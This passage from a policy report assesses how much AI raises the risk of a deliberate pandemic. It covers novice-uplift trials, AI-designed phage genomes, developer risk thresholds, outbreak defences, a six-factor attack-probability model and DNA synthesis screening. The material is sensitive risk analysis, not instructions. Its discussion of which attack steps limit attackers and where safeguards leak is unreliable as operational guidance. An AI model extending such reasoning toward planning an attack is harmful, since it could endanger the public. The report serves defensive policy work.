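That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. People who settled on the right plan were probably more able to begin with, so correct advice for everyone might not have produced a 41% success rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This matters for how long the sceptics' argument will last, because developers can fix bad answers far more easily than they can give users practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of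 the mistakes the team found, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. Both changes should raise uplift, but nobody has yet shown how much of the improvement carries over to a real laboratory.

### Skilled users and design tools

The trial's participants were novices, but AI may help experts more, because they can ask precise questions and discard bad answers. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published a reflection in which a co-author of the trial calls for pilot studies of how much AI helps experts to begin now. These studies would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define.

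The sceptics' case about biological design tools has held up only in part. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues called the tools brittle and judged their danger limited. Since then, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. They made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Some of the new viruses reproduced faster than the natural virus they were modelled on.

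The novelty of the viruses is open to dispute. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a blogger with some academic background in this type of virus compares the AI to a model that has read a famous poem 134 times, receives its opening lines and produces a slightly altered version. On this view, the team showed that AI can vary a virus it was heavily trained on, which is far from inventing one. The blogger nevertheless wants such research to stop.

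A novice would also have to operate the design tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this for the novice. All seven models could identify suitable tools for simple functions, and many scored around 80%. The models did worse on realistic scenarios, and most could not run the tools with complete consistency. This is some evidence that a chatbot could serve as a plain-language interface to a design tool, but only for the first stages of the work.

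### What the developers have concluded

The developers have been more cautious than the sceptics. Since 2025 OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology under its safety rules, a level meant for models that could give novices meaningful help with known threats. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached its CB-1 threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, for novel ones.

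These judgements count against the claim that AI adds no risk, since developers can test their models without safeguards and see results that outsiders can't. But they are decisions about when to take precautions, and a company can reasonably take precautions against something it thinks unlikely. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave novices notable help with planning in Anthropic's own trials, and Zhang and colleagues note that this contributed to the decision to release it under stricter safeguards. But participants in Active Site's laboratory could use the same model, and access to AI made no significant difference to the main result there.

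The best evidence for the sceptics is therefore also the most out of date. No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes the nearest equivalent, a small trial of planning on paper. Novices had five hours to write a plan with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and Reflection concluded that neither offers "material" uplift. Reflection also warns about the small sample and an extreme result, so it is hard to accept that conclusion with much confidence. Because the trial compared the two models with each other, it can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection's laboratory trials are still in their early stages.

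The gap exists more because trials are slow than because they are expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of written tests, but it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR's reflection proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between, and urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. The proposal works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards when a trial shows that the model helps attackers more than expected, which they can't do with open-weight models.

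## The view that prevention leaks and defences matter more

Developers can't tighten the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded, and governments can't recall a laboratory method once it is published. Some researchers see this as a reason to spend first on defences that work after an outbreak has begun. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of SecureBio, makes this case in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He feared that within a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to cause a pandemic on their own. He doubted that any system of controls could stop all of them, but he still wanted controls because they would give governments time to build ways to detect a new disease early and keep people from catching it.

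### Why prevention may only buy time

Biological techniques spread quickly. Esvelt cites research finding that other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance within a year, undergraduates within five years, and high-school students within 12 or 13. If that pattern holds, amateurs in the late 2030s could do some of what only specialists can do in 2026, and AI might make this happen sooner. Active Site's trial gives some reason for doubt, since few of its novices finished the core tasks, though they had weeks to learn rather than years.

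His forecast also depended on researchers finding a virus that could cause a new pandemic and publishing the details, which would make the number of people able to start one jump. In 2022, he wrote that nobody had credibly identified such a virus. He therefore wanted governments to stop funding the search and to require screening of all synthetic DNA, which he thought could cut unauthorised access more than 100-fold. That figure is surprisingly high for someone who thinks only defences can be relied on in the end. But if the number of people with the necessary skill also grew 100-fold, screening that good would only return the risk to its original level.

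*Focus on broad and passive defense technologies*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that better prevention and detection "only delay" the eventual disaster. The post warns that it may not be fully thought through, and a long enough delay would be worth a great deal. Its point about breadth is stronger. A respirator filters air the same way whatever the source of the disease, while a safeguard on a chatbot does nothing to stop a natural outbreak or an attacker who doesn't use the chatbot.

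Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made a similar argument about technology in general: people should speed up inventions that favour defenders over attackers rather than try to slow everything down. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to decide who may use a powerful AI model. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, pointed its audience to a three-month programme for people who want to start companies building such inventions. Bitcoinist reported that Buterin's January 2025 update to his argument also called for strong liability rules and regulation.

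### What defence changes in the formula

Defences mostly lower the harm term of the expected-value formula, but some of their benefit can show up in the probability, because forecasters count only outbreaks above a certain death toll. Suppose defences cut the deaths from an outbreak from 150,000 to 60,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey would no longer count it, so the probability of an "epidemic" would fall even though just as many attacks took place. The average toll of the epidemics still counted might rise, since the smaller ones would be excluded. Adding up expected deaths from outbreaks of every size avoids this confusion.

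Defences may save many more lives from natural outbreaks than from AI-enabled ones. Madhav and colleagues estimate that natural respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year on average over the long run, while Righetti's central estimate for the deaths that AI could add through lone attackers was 12,000. A defence that prevented just 0.5% of the natural deaths would save about as many people as a safeguard that undid Righetti's whole increase. At the top of his probability range, the defence would have to prevent about 7% to match the safeguard. Both estimates come from models with large uncertainties, but even a modestly effective defence could save more lives than the safeguard. Defences would also keep most of their value if the sceptics are right about AI.

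### Detecting an outbreak sooner

Infected people shed viral genetic material into sewage, often before they see a doctor. Laboratories can look for it with targeted tests, which are cheap and sensitive but find only the viruses they are designed to find. They can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search for anything unfamiliar or suspicious. According to Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, this broader method costs more and typically takes at least several days, but it could in theory reveal a virus that nobody thought to look for. Detection saves lives only by letting the rest of the response start earlier.

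How much earlier wastewater testing detects an outbreak depends on what would have detected it otherwise. In *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring*, Reddy, Tsui and colleagues (2026) simulated the arrival of a new respiratory virus in England and Wales. They compared testing intensive care patients with testing wastewater from a quarter to a half of arriving aircraft. If the virus was like the one that causes Covid-19, wastewater testing detected it 22 to 26 days sooner, when there had been 22 to 43 times fewer cases. These figures imply that cases were doubling about every five days.

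The comparison favours wastewater because intensive care can detect a virus only after patients become critically ill. The model also assumes that the virus comes from abroad. If someone released it in Manchester, testing aircraft that land there would help much less. *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada* (Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues, 2026) considered a smaller gain of one to ten days over conventional surveillance.

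Sampling people directly may work better than sampling sewage. Kaufman and Rice (2024), in *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, modelled what share of a population would catch a visibly engineered virus before a monitoring system detected it. They found that sequencing nasal swabs would be about twice as sensitive as sequencing sewage, given a budget of about $1 million a year and a virus that sheds like the Covid virus. They knew many of their inputs only to within a factor of ten and ask readers not to take the results too seriously.

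A more serious problem is that detection may help least against the agents that spread fastest. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) modelled three ways of spotting a new disease in a deployed military population. Environmental sampling did best in their main scenario, but its advantage over waiting for people to report symptoms shrank when the disease was highly transmissible or when most infected people had symptoms.

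Several countries already monitor sewage on a large scale, but mostly for known viruses. The United States had about 1,300 sites in June 2026 (The Sick Times, *Wastewater testing is vital for public health*, 2026). The main American network for untargeted sequencing is far smaller. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 27 sites that serve 13 million people, about 4% of the population. The network has picked up a single case of measles in Illinois, as Adalja and colleagues note, so the method can be very sensitive. Monitoring covers 43% of the population in Sweden and 22% in Switzerland. A Swiss team is building tools to identify every virus in its samples, but these are two to six years away even if the funding lasts, according to Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna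 för nästa pandemi i Sverige*.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Adalja and colleagues found that some American programmes have no connection to the local health officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and that some airport programmes don't routinely send their results to the nearest city.

### Equipment for essential workers

If a very deadly pandemic frightened the staff of power stations, water companies and hospitals into staying at home, those services could fail, and people could die from the failures as well as from the disease. Esvelt wants governments to store respirators for these workers, who he estimates make up about a tenth of the American population. He proposes an improved version of a device that hospitals already use, in which a battery-powered pump pushes filtered air into a mask.

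Esvelt estimates the effect of a powered respirator using measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. Someone who shares a small room with a patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. The respirator would cut that to between one and six, a reduction of more than 99.9%, if it were in perfect condition and worn correctly. Esvelt warns that estimates of infectious doses are very imprecise, and even a few units might infect someone. The figure also covers only one person's exposure in one room, so it can't be converted into deaths avoided without knowing how many workers would wear the device all day and how well everyone else could stay away from one another.

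Esvelt wanted comfortable respirators that leave the face visible, let people drink and still protect a wearer who puts them on badly. In 2022 no affordable device met that standard. He thought a stockpile for a seventh of the population should cost less than $300 per person, but no government appears to have bought one that large by late 2026.

### Cleaner indoor air

Respirators work only if people wear them, whereas ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps protect everyone in a room without any effort. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light can harm skin and eyes, so hospitals have long used lamps that shine above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, and the outermost layers of skin and eyes absorb it, so these lamps could shine on the whole room. Studies so far suggest that it is safe, though evidence on long-term exposure is limited.

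In one laboratory test, far-UVC lamps cleaned the air as effectively as replacing it 184 times an hour, according to *Exploring far-UVC*, a 2025 forum post about a long report by the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity. A hospital operating theatre needs about 20 changes an hour. But people also infect one another at close range and in places without lamps. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, which presents an analysis by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light of all kinds can reduce airborne spread by 30% to 75%, though there is considerable uncertainty about how well it works in ordinary buildings.

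In a simple epidemic model where each infected person initially infects two others, nobody is immune and nobody takes other precautions, about 80% of people eventually catch the disease. If lamps cut transmission by 30%, the share falls to about 51%. If they cut it by 75%, each case infects an average of 0.5 people and the outbreak dies out. With a disease as contagious as measles, where one case might infect 12 people, the same 75% cut reduces that to three, and nearly everyone still catches it.

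These results assume that lamps reduce transmission everywhere, including in homes. If they cut transmission by the full 75% only in places that account for a tenth of it, the share infected would fall from 80% to about 75%. Most of the benefit comes after lamps are widespread, which makes it hard to build up coverage gradually.

Esvelt expected the lamps on sale in 2022 to fail against anything as contagious as measles, because they act too slowly on pathogens that pass between two people in conversation. He estimated that lamps run at the stricter of two exposure limits would eliminate about 80% of airborne pathogens in five minutes, but almost none of those in the droplets that reach a listener within a second. He hoped that brighter lamps, switched on only when people speak, could solve this if further studies showed that they were safe.

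Some hospitals are still testing even the older technology, ultraviolet units that treat the air near the ceiling. In October 2026 CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition that works to reduce infections, announced pilots of these units. It had signed letters of intent with health authorities in Manitoba and British Columbia. Earlier tests found reductions of up to 99.7% in airborne pathogens, and the pilots will examine whether fewer people fall ill.

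### Faster vaccines

Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, manufacturing and distribution take months. The G7 countries have set a goal of 100 days from sequencing to a vaccine. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* that meeting this goal in 2020 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths worldwide. The first vaccines would have arrived roughly seven months sooner, so each month gained would have prevented an average of a little over a million deaths.

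Esvelt uses the omicron variant to argue that 100 days is too slow. Within 100 days of scientists sequencing it in November 2021, omicron had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. Both calculations can be right, because the original Covid virus was less contagious and spread while governments were restricting travel and social contact, so many people had not yet been infected when a vaccine could have reached them. An agent released in several places at once would leave less time. Esvelt also expects that some attackers could produce agents that existing vaccines and drugs don't stop. He supports investment in vaccine factories and trials, but doesn't think a country should rely on them for its survival.

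The other defences could make vaccines much more useful by slowing the spread before doses are available, so two defences can be worth more together than separately. An outbreak of 100 cases that doubles every five days will reach about 100 million cases in 100 days. If cleaner air and masks slow it to a doubling every ten days, it will reach about 100,000.

The United States has been cutting funding for such defences. Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm* reported in December 2026 that Erin Abramsohn, a former official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimates the loss of state and local funding for pandemic response since January 2025 at $11.4 billion. She also counts $2.3 billion in research grants on Covid, vaccines and pandemic preparedness that the government has ended or put on hold. The government has also repeatedly cut research on messenger RNA, the technology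 behind the fastest Covid vaccines.

### Would visible defences deter attackers?

If people expect an attack to fail, fewer may attempt one, so defences could make an outbreak less likely as well as less harmful. This is plausible for groups that want concessions, since a threat is less effective against a country that can detect a disease quickly and protect its people. Esvelt thinks such groups can be deterred to some extent, and states more easily.

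His main worry is the people he calls zealots, who want mass death for its own sake and whom he considers impossible to deter. That may be too strong, because someone who doesn't fear punishment could still be deterred by the prospect of failure. But they would need to know about the defences and believe in them, and few people notice defences such as sewage testing. A contagious disease would also reach countries without any defences, so an attacker who hated humanity could still expect to kill many people. Others might switch to another weapon.

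No deliberate pandemic is on record, so nobody can check whether attempts fall when defences improve. The case for defence holds even if they don't, because defences reduce the deaths an attempt causes. If a set of defences cut those deaths by 40%, expected deaths would fall by 40% with no deterrence, and by 46% if the defences also deterred one attempt in ten.

### Whether anyone will build them

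Esvelt hoped that employers would pay for germicidal lamps without a government mandate. Common infections cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or about $2,000 per worker. But at the prices he quotes, lamps for 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If ten people work there, illness costs their employer at most $20,000 a year, and lamps that prevented between 30% and 75% of it would save $6,000 to $15,000, so most employers would lose money. Prices have fallen since, and Esvelt expected light-emitting diodes to become much cheaper, but only after their efficiency had improved at least 50-fold. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on the future of biosecurity, argues that the business case "requires another pandemic".

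That leaves governments to build defences on this scale, which would take years. Respirators still need development, lamps need safety studies, and the sequencing tools are unfinished. If AI adds most of its risk before then, screening and model safeguards will have to provide much of the protection, even if they leak. Esvelt's own plan puts delay first for this reason. Delay is most valuable to a government that uses the time to build defences. From 2020 to 2025 the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance, enough to cover some 45% of Americans, according to Adalja and colleagues. It received $155 million for this work for 2026, and the president's budget requested $70 million for 2027.

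## Estimating the probability from the steps of an attack

People who disagree about what prevention and defence can achieve often disagree first about how likely an attack is. Comparing their overall probabilities doesn't help much, because two people can differ a hundredfold without finding out why. If they divide the attack into steps and estimate each one, they can at least see where they part ways. Righetti does this in his model of attacks by lone actors and groups of up to five. The model multiplies six factors:

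*people with the education and money × share able to make a virus × share who overcome practical obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does*

The first five give the yearly probability of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and the sixth converts that probability into expected deaths. The first four have different values for three groups of people, because a biologist with a doctorate and years in a laboratory is far more likely to succeed than a novice, but there are far more novices. These are the central values without help from AI.

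| Factor | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

For every group, a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average.

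### Where the values come from

The number of people is the best-supported estimate. Righetti started from US degree statistics, reduced the totals to account for people who could not afford the equipment or whose skills were out of date, and scaled them up to the whole world. Even so, his 90% range for the number of biologists is 40,000 to 400,000.

The specialists he interviewed disagreed strongly about laboratory skill. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts had given highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance and novices 0% to 5%. Answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey implied about 11% for the biologists and 1% for the graduates. As a rough check, he borrowed error rates from other skilled work.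 If a procedure has 14 hard steps and people make a mistake on 3% of them, as one study found for surgery, 65% of attempts will contain no mistake. He wrote before Active Site published its laboratory trial, so he had no direct measurement of what novices can do.

Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti used the survey and case studies of terrorists to estimate that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. He compared this with how quickly people abandon diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of 100 people who put in a month, 32 would reach three months and eight would reach a year. On the survey's figures, the few graduates who last at least six months account for about 85% of the group's chance of success. AI would therefore have to help novices succeed much sooner to raise the total chance of success by a lot.

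The practical obstacles include obtaining materials, finding somewhere to work and avoiding the police. The evidence on these obstacles comes from other crimes. In a database of attempts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 10 of the 48 lone actors who sought biological agents obtained them. Two of 32 plots to kill American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, and 18 of 23 large heists succeeded. These rates range from 6% to 78%, so any estimate based on them requires considerable judgement. Righetti then adjusted his figure upwards, because anyone who has already managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than most criminals.

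Motive is even harder to estimate. Someone counts as trying if they spend at least a month on making a virus in order to cause an epidemic. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates from past bioterrorists who might have wanted an epidemic if they could have caused one, and about 0.1 per million from known plots against American presidents. He chose a value between the two for the graduates, 0.03. But an appendix to the same report uses violent crimes and the number of people who hold extreme beliefs to estimate that about one person in a billion would try each year, which is 30 times lower. The appendix may come from an earlier draft, but the gap shows how weakly the evidence constrains this number. If motive were 30 times rarer in every group, the yearly probability would be 30 times lower.

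Righetti gives fewer details about the fifth factor because the subject is sensitive. He estimates a 40% chance that at least one virus already known to science could cause an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a virus, and an 80% chance that it would then spread despite the public health response. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He bases the last factor on the history of natural epidemics. Most of his sources imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but a few enormous epidemics account for much of that. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

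### What the factors add up to

For the biologists, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 people able to carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts a year per million such people, one of them would try about every 170 years. One attempt in five would start an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic from this group is about 0.12%. The same calculation gives 0.03% for the graduates and 0.005% for everyone else. The sum is Righetti's central estimate of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. About three quarters of the total comes from the biologists, who are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model.

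His main AI scenario assumes that a trial shows AI raising the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points, and that AI helps graduates write attack plans that national security judges rate as satisfactory. No published trial has yet found laboratory uplift on that scale. Righetti raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for the graduates, from 20% to 40% for the biologists and to 1% for other adults. He also doubles the share of the two less skilled groups who try, because more people attempt something when they think it will work. He leaves the practical obstacles unchanged because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help people plan, but the people who reached that stage would be less exceptional.

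| Result | Without help from AI | Main AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because the added novices are much less likely to try than the biologists. Under the central values, the biologists' share of the risk falls from about three quarters to about a fifth. Measures aimed at novices would therefore achieve little in the first scenario but a great deal in the second.

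A further scenario covers amplification, in which AI helps to find more dangerous viruses. The probability rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year because Righetti assumes that the average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

### Two problems in the published figures

The summary table in Righetti's report labels the third factor as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". Taken literally, the label means that two thirds of the biologists fail at this stage and two thirds of the novices get through. The chapter on practical obstacles treats nearly the same percentages as success rates and explains why biologists should do better. By coincidence, both readings give a yearly probability of about 0.15%. But the literal one implies more than 200,000 capable people, while the other implies about 98,000, close to the reported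 89,000. The label is evidently wrong. (The chapter's text also mentions a 50% success rate for the less skilled groups where its table has 26%. Using 50% would raise the baseline to about 0.19%.)

The reported deaths don't match the other figures either. Multiplying 2.5 million by 0.15% gives 3,750 deaths a year, not the reported 2,000, and multiplying it by 1.05% gives about 26,000, not 14,000. This is probably because 2,000 and 14,000 are medians from his computer simulations, whereas 2.5 million is an average that includes rare, enormous epidemics.

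This matters for the value of safeguards because expected deaths are an average. Righetti used lognormal distributions for many of his inputs, which means that very high values are possible but rare. If his simulated deaths also follow a lognormal distribution, their average is about four times their median, or roughly 8,000 a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. The increase of 12,000 deaths behind his $100 billion estimate would then be closer to 50,000.

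GovAI's web page for Righetti's report gives lower numbers (a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year), but these are not the report's central estimates.

### When one factor changes another

Halving any one factor for all three groups halves the result. A measure that halved everyone's chance of overcoming the practical obstacles would lower the baseline from 0.15% to 0.075%. A measure that halved only the graduates' chance of succeeding in the laboratory would lower the baseline by about 10%, because graduates contribute about a fifth of the total. In the AI scenario they contribute about 60%, so the same measure would cut the risk by about 30%.

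This arithmetic works only if changing one factor doesn't change the others. Suppose AI doubles the share of people able to make a virus, and 50% more people try because they hear it has become easier. The risk then triples. A safeguard could also lower both factors. If it halved the rate of laboratory success and discouraged a third of would-be attackers, the risk would fall by two thirds.

Links between factors can also make a safeguard less useful than it looks. Suppose 100 people can do the laboratory work. Fifty are well organised and have a 40% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, and the other 50 are disorganised and have a 10% chance, so 25 succeed. A safeguard that stops the disorganised group halves the number of people who can do the laboratory work but prevents only five of the 25 successes, or 20%. Model safeguards may work somewhat like this, since the people they stop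 most easily are probably the ones most likely to fail later anyway.

In Righetti's tests, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who attempt an attack, to one in a million, left them below 33,000. Doing both took them above 100,000. His AI scenario relies on this combined effect. Without the assumption that more people would try, its central values give a probability of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the added risk therefore comes from a guess about motive, which a laboratory trial could not measure.

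### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to read a draft, enter their own values and then give overall estimates, which did not have to match the product of those values. He chose specialists whose published views differed and advised everyone to spend about five hours on it. The reviewers' median probability was 0.1% a year without AI (0.01–1%) and 0.6% in the main AI scenario (0.1–3.3%). Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

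The reviewers agreed fairly closely with Righetti about the baseline but less closely about the effect of AI. The median specialist thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure. One reviewer wrote that they did not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone actor. Another kept the motive figures unchanged because raising them seemed too speculative. Doing the same in Righetti's estimate, with no other change, would bring its central values close to the reviewers' 0.6%.

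This is a useful check on his reasoning, but the reviewers' estimates aren't independent of his. They saw his numbers and arguments before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The five superforecasters had also considered the subject before, since the Forecasting Research Institute recommended them because of their answers to its 2025 survey. The reviewers disagreed more than the medians suggest. On some factors, two reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap. Four thought that people with technical training are less likely to turn to terrorism, and two argued the opposite.

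### Objections to putting numbers on terrorism

Engineers developed this kind of risk model for machines, which can fail but don't change their behaviour to get around safety measures. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011) that terrorists gather information and choose their method after looking at the defences, so a fixed probability for each step can mislead the people who plan those defences. A committee of the American National Academies made a related criticism of the US government's model of bioterrorism risk in 2008.

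The objection is less serious for estimates of today's risk, which can include the ways attackers already adapt. The effect of a new safeguard is much harder to predict, because attackers will respond to the safeguard itself. An analyst who simply halves the third factor assumes that nobody who meets the new obstacle will try another route. The analyst can re-estimate the factor with that response included, but will need evidence about behaviour that past attacks may not supply.

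Critics also point to the lack of data. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, noted that comparing predictions of rare events with the past reveals little about how accurate the predictions are. Similar models can also lead to opposite conclusions, as Matthew Bunn's and John Mueller's estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism did. Righetti accepts much of this criticism. His answer is to keep the model simple, explain the reasoning behind each number, include people who disagree, and publish a calculator in which readers can change the inputs. These steps let a critic reject a particular number instead of the whole conclusion, though they don't make the estimates accurate. Governments also have to decide how much to spend whether or not they estimate the probability.

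Motive is the hardest step to estimate from the available data, because public records leave out plots that people abandoned or that the police stopped quietly. For one well-known poison, public records suggest about 0.3 American cases a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it is above ten. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so an average over several decades may be a poor guide to the next decade. Security agencies may have better information, but they rarely publish it.

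These doubts affect the size of the risk more than the ratio between the two scenarios. If motive is 30 times rarer than Righetti thinks in every group, both of his probabilities are 30 times too high, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. The same goes for errors in the chance that a release spreads. So the model supports the claim that AI could raise the risk several times over better than it supports any particular yearly percentage. But the value of a safeguard depends on that percentage. With motive 30 times rarer, undoing AI's whole effect would remove about 0.03 percentage points of yearly risk instead of 0.9.

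A probability estimated from a long chain of steps may also be too low. People tend to judge each step for an average attacker, when they should judge it for the few who got through all the previous steps. They may also hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked for an overall estimate partly to correct for it.

### A more general risk chain

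Righetti built partly on Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a paper on whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or the few with great resources. Sandberg and Nelson modelled an attack as a series of steps, with success at each step depending on the attacker's abilities. They found that the attacker would probably be one of the few with great resources, but that if an attack took fewer steps, the larger group could quickly become the more likely source. They didn't try to estimate a yearly probability.

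The number of steps in an attack can determine whether experts or novices account for most successful attacks. Suppose there are 100 novices for every expert, and that an expert succeeds at each step 90% of the time and a novice 50%. If an attack takes ten steps, an expert has a 35% chance of completing it and a novice about 0.1%, so experts account for 78% of successful attacks. If it takes three steps, the chances are 73% and 12.5%, and novices account for about 94%.

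The same shift occurs in Righetti's AI scenario, where the biologists go from contributing most of the risk to about a fifth of it. The two models share assumptions, so this isn't independent confirmation, but Sandberg and Nelson's version shows that the result doesn't depend on Righetti's numbers. They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. Making an easy step slightly harder may therefore achieve little, and AI that removes the hardest step could make attackers much more likely to succeed.

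### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasters can also skip the steps and estimate the outcome directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 14 counted as specialists in biological risk. Williams reports each group's median forecast for the number of events of various kinds by 2050.

| Events expected by 2050 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
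|---|---|---|
| Non-state attacks with at least 1,000 deaths | 1 | 2 |
| State attacks with at least 1,000 deaths | 1 | 1.4 |
| Non-state attacks with at least 100,000 deaths | 0.038 | 0 |
| State attacks with at least 100,000 deaths | 0.15 | 0 |
| Laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The superforecasters expected 0.038 large non-state attacks over 28 years, or about 0.14% a year, which is almost exactly Righetti's baseline. They made this forecast before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The match is partly luck, because their figure covers organised groups as well as lone actors, which should make it higher than his, but uses a death threshold ten times higher, which should make it lower.

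The forecasters disagreed about what to count as a precedent, a choice Righetti also faced. They could count only successful attacks, add failed and suspected ones, or also include people who would have used a biological weapon if they had been able to get one. Most counted only events that met the exact terms of the question, so for most types of attack they started from zero. Many doubted that anyone would choose a weapon that is expensive to develop and impossible to aim. Others replied that states without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a group hoping to kill everyone would not need to aim it.

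The specialists' answers deserve some caution because eight of the 14 were graduate students and the organisers had recruited partly among people interested in threats to human survival. The two groups' estimates of the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen did not converge over months of discussion. The superforecasters lowered their probability about tenfold, while the specialists raised theirs slightly. Williams lists published estimates of extinction risk from 0.01% to the philosopher Toby Ord's 3.3%, although Ord's includes any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects and covers the period to 2120.

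### Risks outside the model

Righetti chose lone actors because they are among the least capable attackers today, so AI has the most room to change what they can do. His model is therefore better suited to measuring AI's effect than the total risk. It excludes states, laboratory accidents, and groups as large as Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more than five people working on its weapons. Righetti suggests that accidents may partly explain why the experts in the 2025 survey gave a baseline of 0.3%, twice his own.

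The omissions could be larger than the part he models. In the tournament, the superforecasters expected four times as many large attacks from states as from everyone else. They expected seven countries to appear to have biological weapons programmes by 2050, and the specialists expected 10 or 11. AI may help states less than it helps novices, so the risk it adds could still come mostly from small groups. But if the superforecasters are right about who carries out large attacks, a measure that halved non-state attacks would prevent only about 10% of deliberate pandemics.

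## How much screening of synthetic DNA orders can prevent

One of the practical obstacles in Righetti's model is getting the materials. Screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA makes that harder. How much this reduces the risk depends partly on how good the screening is and on how many attackers would have failed to get the materials even without it.

### Why synthesis is a control point

A genetic sequence on a computer is a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA. It can't infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule. For long molecules, most laboratories send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. Chan and colleagues call this step "the natural place to interpose a safeguard", because it comes between designing the sequence and producing a living organism.

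CSIS reports that in 2017 two Canadian scientists rebuilt an extinct animal virus for about $100,000, starting with pieces of DNA they had ordered from a supplier. They wanted to improve vaccines and cancer treatments, but their work raised alarm about what others might rebuild.

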